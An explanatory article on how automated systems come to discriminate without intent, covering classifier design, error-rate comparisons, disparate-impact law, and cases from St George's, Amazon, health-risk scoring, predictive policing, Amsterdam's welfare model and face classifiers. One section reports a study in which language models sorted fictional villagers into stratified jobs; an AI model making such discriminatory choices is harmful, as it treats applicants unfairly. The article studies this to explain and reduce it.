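# How AI systems come to discriminate without anyone intending it

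## What counts as bias when nobody intended it

A computer system has algorithmic bias when it systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. Researchers have found such bias in software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, estimates who will commit another crime, matches faces and removes posts from social networks. Designers can build it in on purpose, but often it is unintended. In those cases, the engineers write no rule about the group and learn of the bias only when somebody counts the system's mistakes for each group separately.

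Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as harmful and harmless. Engineers rarely write the sorting rule. They give a learning program thousands of past cases labeled with the right answers, and the program learns which features go with which answer. The rule comes from the examples, usually in a form that nobody can read, and any skew in the examples can carry over into it.

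### How people make a classifier

A program can only predict something definite, so its developers must first decide exactly what it should predict. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a survey for philosophers, gives the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. Success might mean grades, salary after graduation, or the respect of other students. If the university chooses grades, the year it chooses also matters. If minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades, and an admissions office that relies on the first-year model will reject more of them.

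Next the company collects examples. Someone chooses which posts to include, from which users, in which languages and over which months. A sample that represents one place or time can misrepresent another. Suresh and Guttag (2021) note in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that Boston's data from thirty years ago probably don't represent Boston now.

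Each example then needs a label, the answer that the system learns to reproduce. Some labels come from people called annotators. The company picks them, writes their instructions and decides what happens when two of them disagree. Other systems take their labels from records, such as whether a past borrower repaid, but earlier decisions leave gaps in those records. For instance, a university knows how its admitted students did but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. This is called the selective labels problem.

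In training, the program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. Engineers choose how to measure closeness, usually as an average over all examples, so a group that supplies a twentieth of the examples has roughly a twentieth of the influence on the measure. Engineers also hold some examples back from training. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, a team with 1,000 examples trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between versions and keeps 300 for a final test. The team also decides what to count in that test, such as unpaid loans, which worry lenders, or undeserved refusals, which worry applicants.

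The finished classifier gives every new post a score, which is higher the more likely the post is to be harmful. The company has to set a threshold, and the system acts on any post that scores at or above it. The mathematics doesn't determine what the threshold should be. A threshold of 30% will catch more harmful posts than one of 90%, but it will also flag more harmless ones. By choosing a threshold, the company decides how many wrongful removals it will accept to avoid missing one threat. The system may then delete the post, hide it or pass it to a human moderator, and the company decides whether the author can appeal.

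### Counting the mistakes in two groups

A hypothetical example shows how such a system can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and one classifier checks them all using the same threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 18 | 72 |
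| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 53% |

The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that the system fails to flag, which is 20 out of 100 in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, which is 18 out of 900 for A and 72 out of 900 for B. Someone in B who writes a harmless post is therefore four times as likely to have it flagged. A moderator who sees only the flagged posts would find that about four in five of A's are harmful, compared with barely more than half of B's.

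None of this shows up in the combined figures. Over all 2,000 posts, the system is right 93.5% of the time and its false positive rate is 5%. Suresh and Guttag warn that single figures like these, which developers like because they make models easy to compare, can hide poor performance on a subgroup. The people who use a system and the people subject to it also care about different rows of the table. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, officers may want a low miss rate, while the people living under the system may want a low false positive rate.

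The base rate, meaning the share of a group's posts that are harmful, is 10% for both A and B, which keeps the comparison simple. Real groups often have different base rates, and then the share of flags that are correct differs even when the error rates are identical. If only 10 of A's 1,000 posts were harmful, a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2% would produce 8 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so only 29% of the flags would be correct. This arithmetic creates a conflict between measures of fairness, which researchers worked out in 2016.

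Scores, like flags, can mislead. A score is calibrated when it matches the share of posts with that score that are harmful, so about 80% of posts scored 80% should be harmful. Suppose the system had given every flagged post in the table a score of 80%. That would be nearly right for A, but only 53% of B's flagged posts are harmful. The score would overstate the danger for B, and a moderator who relied on it would be too quick to agree that a post is harmful.

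A system can treat B differently even if the company never recorded who belongs to B, because another feature can act as a proxy that reveals group membership. A dialect word, a home district or the name of a school can be a proxy. If members of B often use a word that also appears in many of the posts labelled harmful, the classifier will give their harmless posts higher scores too. Deleting a column that names the group would not help, because the word would still be in the posts.

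### No intent, and sometimes no error

"Without intent" here means that no rule in the system names the group and no designer wants the group to fare worse. People still chose the definition, the sample, the labels, the measure of success and the threshold. The description also fits less well once the result is known. An engineer who has seen the 8% and leaves the filter as it is may still not want the result, but can no longer call it unforeseen.

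Fazelpour and Danks reject what they call the neutrality thesis, the claim that an algorithm is only mathematics and that bias belongs to the people who use it. They argue that developers tune an algorithm to do well by some standard, and that choosing the standard means valuing one kind of performance above another. But they grant that whether a system is biased depends on more than its code. The same program could be unbiased at a university that gives extra support to students with low predictions, and biased at one that refuses them places.

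They deliberately define bias only as a systematic deviation from some norm, so whether a prediction is biased depends on the norm chosen. Predictions are statistically biased if they depart systematically from the historical record, and morally biased if they depend in an illegitimate way on something like a student's gender. A prediction can be biased in one sense but not the other. If racism at a university holds minority students back, a model that accurately predicts their lower rate of success has no statistical bias, but an admissions office that acts on its predictions will perpetuate that injustice. Raising the predictions to correct for the racism would introduce a statistical bias for a moral reason.

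Unequal outcomes do not prove that a filter has made errors. If B had written 200 harmful posts and A 100, a perfect filter would remove twice as many from B. Whether that is unfair would depend on what the company counts as harmful and perhaps on why the groups differ, and error rates measure neither. A worse problem in practice is that a biased filter can appear accurate. Engineers measure error against the labels, so if annotators have marked B's harmless posts as harmful, a filter that repeats their mistake will be scored as correct. Researchers began to document this problem in 2019.

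### Where the difference comes in

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the first widely used account of these problems in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), years before machine learning spread to such decisions. They called a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. This definition excludes programs that fail at random and programs that err consistently without treating anyone unfairly.

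They divided bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design the system, and it exists before the system does. An annotator's dislike of B's dialect would be an example. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, as when a booking screen has room for only a few flights and the airlines lower down the list lose customers. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances no longer match what the designers assumed. A filter that was fair when released may become unfair three years later because one group's slang has changed. Emergent bias is the most useful category for understanding bias without intent, because it can arise even if nothing was wrong when the designers finished.

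Suresh and Guttag followed a machine learning system from the first data to its daily use and found seven places where harm can enter. They objected to the common remark that a system goes wrong because "data is biased", since it treats the data as a finished object and leaves out the people who produced it.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | Text in which "nurse" goes with women and "engineer" with men |
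| Representation bias | The sample holds too few people of some kind | Pregnant patients, perhaps 5% of a dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, or a worse one for some groups | Managers watch one factory more closely and so record more mistakes there |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same signal means different things | Tweets that look aggressive but quote a local rapper |
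| Learning bias | The goal or method of training widens gaps in performance | Shrinking a model costs most accuracy on rare kinds of cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will meet | A face benchmark with few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

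Separating the sources of bias matters because they need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague builds a model that rates job applicants from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and finds that it seldom recommends women. He adds more women to the data, but nothing changes. More data helped the first model because it had lacked examples, but the second had learned the raters' judgement of women, which the new examples repeated.

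The story is made up, and the framework sorts causes without estimating how common each one is. Its categories also overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. For example, a training method that favours frequent cases does more damage where a group is already scarce in the data. They chose not to publish a checklist of remedies because they feared it would suggest that a complete one exists. Still, the story's point applies to groups A and B. The gap between 2% and 8% would look the same whether B's posts were too few, badly labelled or full of words that the model misreads, so someone has to find out which before trying to fix it.

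### Intent and effect in law

American law treats intentional discrimination and unequal effect as separate wrongs. An employer who turns people away because of their race discriminates intentionally, and a court will want evidence of that intent. A neutral practice that burdens one group more than others has a disparate impact, which can be challenged without proof of intent. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company had required a high-school diploma and passing marks on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out Black workers far more often, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The theory also came to be applied in housing and credit, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes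 in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

To win a disparate impact case, a plaintiff must show more than a difference in outcomes. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the advocacy group Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes three steps: the plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity, the company may answer that the practice serves a business necessity, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. This is usually the only claim that fits a classifier nobody meant to be unfair. European law has a similar claim, indirect discrimination, which also requires no proof of intent. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and Britain's Equality Act 2010, an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless whoever applies it can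 justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In the United States the federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine since April 23, 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing it. His order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces in full, rests on the argument that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ and so pushes companies into "racial balancing". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for bodies that receive federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). These repeals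 matter because private parties had no right to sue under those rules. In employment, the Justice Department on June 9, 2026 declared unconstitutional the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, and argued that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. But Title VII itself still stands, as do private lawsuits and state laws, as lawyers at the firm Polsinelli point out in National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). New York has strengthened its own statute.

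A company that discovers a gap between groups may be sued whether or not it changes its classifier. If it keeps the classifier, rejected applicants may sue over the effect. If it changes the classifier because of the racial outcome, others may sue over the change. The city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because almost everyone who scored high enough was white and no one was Black. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated intentionally because it lacked strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. On October 19, 2026, the Court took up a related question in a dispute over selective middle schools in Maryland. The justices will consider whether people who say that a race-neutral policy targets them must show disproportionate harm to prove intent, as Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school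 admissions*. The outcome could also affect how courts handle disparate impact in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

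## Systems trained on past decisions, from the 1980s

One of the earliest documented cases comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places, and staff read the application forms to decide whom to interview. In the 1970s a staff member, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to take over this first round. He wanted to save his colleagues work and hoped the program would be more consistent than they were. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how he studied the way the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the first-round selection.

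In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program marked down women and people with non-European names. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The program may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or origin. According to Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had turned down.

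### How a copy of a decision inherits its prejudice

A made-up example shows where such weights come from. Suppose a panel grades applicants on exam results and references, and takes off 5 points, perhaps without noticing, when a name sounds foreign. If a programmer imitates the panel using only results and references, the program's grades will be 5 points higher than the panel's for every applicant with a foreign-sounding name. Giving such names a weight of minus 5 removes the difference. The programmer's method cannot distinguish a penalty from a judgement of merit, because both are patterns in the grades. At St George's, the high correlation with the panel's grades looked like a sign of quality, but it also meant that the program reproduced the panel's prejudice. Franglen adjusted the weights by hand, whereas a learning program adjusts them automatically.

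The discrimination at St George's was only partly unintentional. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. The school even had a better record than most of its rivals, with non-European names making up 12% of its students, compared with 5% at Westminster. But somebody had to write the step that turned a surname and a birthplace into a race, so the program did contain a rule about race. The Commission also complained that many staff had no idea what was in the program and that those who did know failed to report the bias. According to Collier's (2020) *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when confronted. That is his accuser's memory more than thirty years later, but it suggests that Franglen knew about the bias and had not thought he needed to stop it.

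### Why deleting the column doesn't help

Deleting names and sex from the data may not remove the bias, because other details can stand in for them. Suppose the imaginary panel's programmer deletes both but keeps where each applicant went to school. In one district, 80% of applicants have foreign names, compared with 10% everywhere else. The old grades still include the 5-point penalty, so they average 4 points lower than applicants' results merit in that district and half a point lower elsewhere. A program fitted to these grades will take 3.5 points off for the district. If the data also include a second clue, such as a language certificate, the program can reproduce more of the original penalty. Applicants from the district with English names now lose points too.

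Amazon had this problem with a recruiting tool. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral. But Dastin also reported that the programs favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". By early 2017 Amazon had given up on the tool because it couldn't be sure of having found every such word, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring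 tool*.

The story depends on anonymous sources, who also said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon published no figures on how many women the tool had marked down. But the mechanism is hardly in doubt. Goodman points out in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

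Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst gave a general explanation in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law review article that also discusses St George's. They use the term "redundant encoding" for cases where other columns in the data carry the same information as a deleted one. The features that reveal group membership are often also the ones that best predict the outcome, so an employer has to choose between accepting worse predictions and keeping the disparity.

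This also makes a disparate impact claim harder to win. Barocas and Selbst argued that a model that predicts job performance would usually count as a business necessity, even if its correlations reflect past prejudice.

Deleting the column also makes the bias harder to find. The Commission that investigated St George's recommended that the national application form start asking about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them. Without that question on the form, nobody could compare the minority share of a school's applicants with the minority share of the students it admitted.

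Disparities can appear even when a system doesn't use résumés. Stanford University (2026) describes an audit of one vendor's hiring algorithms, which rank people by how they play assessment games. The audit covered about 4 million applications from 3 million people. About 26% of the applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people were for positions where the results disadvantaged their group enough to count as adverse impact under American employment standards. The disparity alone doesn't show its cause. How someone plays could act as a proxy for race, and the companies may also have chosen a poor measure of a good employee.

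### Predicting the wrong thing

A poor measure of that kind can do harm even when the records contain no prejudiced decision about any particular person. The best-known example is a program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients are the sickest.

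Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had an unusual chance to check this because they obtained both the program's scores and the patients' medical and billing records. They studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The researchers compared how many chronic illnesses Black and white patients with the same score had.

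At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

The reason was unequal access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that even equal spending didn't mean equal need, because more of the spending on Black patients went on things like emergency treatment for diabetes complications.

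The developers would not have found this by checking the program's predictions against its labels, because the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as a later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, points out. The scores were calibrated for cost but not for health. The mistake was in the choice of target, so finding it required comparing the scores with a different outcome.

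To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A more often quoted figure, 46.5%, comes from a separate calculation of an ideal selection, not from a trained model. They started with the original program's selection, in which 17.7% of patients were Black, and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared.

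The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which cut the bias by more than four fifths on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. This is one of the more successful repairs on record, and it was possible because the hospital's files already contained a better target. Even that target is imperfect, because people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnoses will also understate how sick they are.

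Developers often can't measure what they want to predict, so they use a stand-in, and the choice of inputs then matters more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which reworks the hospital example, argues that adding information can make such predictions worse, although developers usually assume it makes them better. Its example is a system that uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. Where a person lives may have little to do with whether they commit crimes but a lot to do with whether police are around to arrest them. Adding the neighbourhood would then improve the prediction of arrests but worsen the prediction of crime.

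### How decisions shape the next set of records

Arrests have a further problem, because a system that predicts them also influences where they happen. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance police have recorded 55 offences in the first and 45 in the second. Each day a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol finds five offences there, as it would have in the other district, and adds them to the records. Nobody patrols the second district, so its offences go unrecorded. After 10 days the count is 105 to 45, and after 100 days it is 555 to 45, so the first district has more than 92% of the recorded crime. To an analyst who checked the program against these records, it would seem to be working very well.

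Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts. Surveys indicated that people of different races used drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at white ones. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would uncover 20% more offences wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those offences to the data. The algorithm's forecasts for the areas it was already targeting rose further.

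In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported a field trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols that followed an algorithm and patrols that followed human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, a predictive policing company. The result is evidence that the algorithm did no worse than the analysts during the trial. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the trial doesn't show that either sent patrols to the right places.

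In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues model a policing program mathematically as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day the program draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a level that depends on early luck. When one district has even slightly more crime, nearly all the balls are eventually its colour, so it receives nearly all the patrols. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

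The proposed remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more likely the program was to send a patrol to that district. Suppose the program has an 80% chance of sending a patrol to district A and a 20% chance of sending it to B. An offence discovered in B should then count four times as much as one discovered in A, to make up for the missing patrols. This only works if the program sometimes sends patrols to B, because otherwise there are no discoveries from B to reweight.

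Lenders and courts face the selective labels problem too. A court that uses a risk score such as COMPAS can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. One way to find out is to make some decisions against the model's recommendation. A bank could lend to a few of the people its model would turn down to learn whether they repay, but some of those loans will go bad and the bank will lose money on them.

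### Language models and invented groups

A language model can get into a similar loop during a single conversation, with no old records and no retraining. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago demonstrated this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), using a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional town whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each village applies for a job, and the player picks one of them. The player then learns whether the choice was a success and earns a point if it was. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player isn't told this.

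The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, to calculate how far a player had sorted the villages into different types of work. A village has an entropy of 2 bits if its people are spread evenly over the four types, and 0 if they all do the same type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four villages, so it runs from 0, when every village has an even spread, to 2, when each village does only one type of work. A village split equally between two types would score 1.

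| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a direct answer | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. The paper's first version lists 16 models, while InternetUA's *На основі власного досвіду* (July 2026), a press account, counts 15. Each model played 30 times with each style of prompt. Within a model family, newer and larger models sorted the villages more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models tend to do better, however, on standard tests of bias, which ask about real groups.

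The researchers compared separate games to check whether the names themselves had influenced the models. The village that supplied the doctors in one game often supplied some other kind of worker in the next, and the models' choices varied between games about as much as people's did. Claude Sonnet 4 varied less than the others when it answered directly, so a fixed preference may account for part of its result. For most of the others, early luck is the better explanation. When a Tufa doctor did well, for example, the model chose another Tufa the next time it needed a doctor, so it seldom got evidence that a Weki would have done just as well.

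The game's high success rates explain some of the sorting, but not all of it. Every choice succeeds nine times out of ten, so a player who keeps repeating the first success loses no points. Wu and colleagues therefore lowered the chance of success to 10%, and most models spread the jobs more evenly. However, only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each with one style of prompt, got below the level of random assignment. When the researchers gave GPT-4o more realistic odds, which varied by job from 6% to 87%, its index rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned first.

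In another version, the models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. The models relied less on ethnicity when the added details were more relevant. Real employers know far more about applicants than the name of a village, so the basic game probably exaggerates what would happen in real hiring.

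Asking the models to be fair helped only somewhat, and making their answers more random did little. Rewarding them for variety worked much better. The researchers offered a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of people from the same village already hired for that type of job, so the first hire earned one extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment would. Variety doesn't reduce the number of successful hires in this game, because the villages really are equal. The researchers acknowledge that the same bonus could reduce it if some groups had less education and succeeded less often at certain jobs.

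*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) describes a second experiment with a similar result. Several language-model agents worked together in a simulation, knowing one another only by number. They still formed stereotypes about particular agents within individual runs, but with no consistent pattern across runs. Neither experiment involved real applicants, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. The results do show that removing every existing prejudice from a model's training data would not be enough to prevent discrimination if the model then makes a long series of decisions and can see how each one turned out.

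### Amsterdam's attempt to correct the records

The city of Amsterdam knew about most of these problems when it began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019. That same year, news broke that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more real errors among them and treat every group fairly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*, describes the project. The technical audit is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

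Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes because they could act as proxies. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its training data was selective. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, which is a weakness of labels from paid annotators too.

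When the city tested the model on recent applications in 2022, it found a strong bias against migrants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to receive a wrongful flag. Lighthouse Reports obtained the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and they show how much depends on the measure:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
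| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because its flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data, and 47% of the Dutch, were labelled "investigation worthy". They can't show whether the non-Dutch applicants had made more errors or had just been treated with more suspicion.

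The city chose to equalise the second measure, wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in a group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training data, giving less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation and more weight to cases in which one had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

In the textbook version of this technique, each case gets the weight that would make group and label unrelated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 files are from non-Western applicants, and half of all the files are labeled "investigation worthy". If nationality and label were unrelated, 150 of the 300 would have that label. If 200 have it, each of those gets a weight of 150/200, or 0.75, and each of the other 100 non-Western files gets 150/100, or 1.5. Once all the files are weighted this way, the training data contain no overall link between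 nationality and the label. Using the method means assuming that bias produced the link, and it corrects only for the groups that somebody has chosen. Amsterdam corrected only for nationality.

On the test data, the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and internal tests showed it to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of algorithms, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups such as migrant women. The city's Participation Council, which represents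 welfare recipients, had already asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone to find them was disproportionate.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

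Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the threshold. A model trained on files in which half the people were suspect gives scores that are too high in a population where few are, and the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The pilot's applicants may have differed from the people in the earlier data, so a correction that worked on that data may not have worked for them.

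Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not be sure that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later told the council that he would have found such a biased system very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

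Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. While testing the model, the city had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

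## Groups with too few training examples, from 2015

In 2015 Google's Photos app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem was still unsolved eight years later. Unlike the program at St George's, the app had no prejudiced panel to imitate. It more likely failed because it had learned from too few photographs of dark-skinned people, and ordinary training does little to make up for such a shortage.

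### What averaging does to a small group

With two groups, the average error that training usually minimises is

L = πA·LA + πB·LB

where LA and LB are the average errors within each group, and πA and πB are the groups' shares of the data. Suppose A supplies 95% of the examples and B 5%. Cutting A's error by one percentage point lowers L by 0.95 points. B's error would have to fall by 19 points to lower it as much.

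Suppose the program can produce either of two classifiers. The first is wrong about 4% of A's cases and 20% of B's, so its average error is 4.8%. The second is wrong about 5% of the cases in both groups, so its average error is 5%. The program will select the first because its average error is lower, even though it is far less accurate for B. An engineer can change this by counting each of B's examples 19 times, which gives the two groups equal influence. The average errors then become 12% and 5%, so the program selects the second classifier.

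Averaging only does this kind of damage when lowering the error for A raises it for B. That needn't happen if the same features work for both groups, or if the model is large enough to learn both sets of patterns. But a small group also gives the program less to learn from, and reweighting can't change that. If the data contain 50 people from B, counting each of them 19 times adds no information about anyone else in B, and the program may just memorise the 50.

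### Testing face classifiers on a balanced set

Developers can easily overlook a neglected group if their test data have the same gap as their training data. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first and 86.2% of the second. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, a benchmark that the American government had released as geographically diverse.

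For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped the three darkest as "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female.

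| Share of faces misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The programs chose between only two answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. IBM's program was wrong about more than a third of the darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each program's mistakes.

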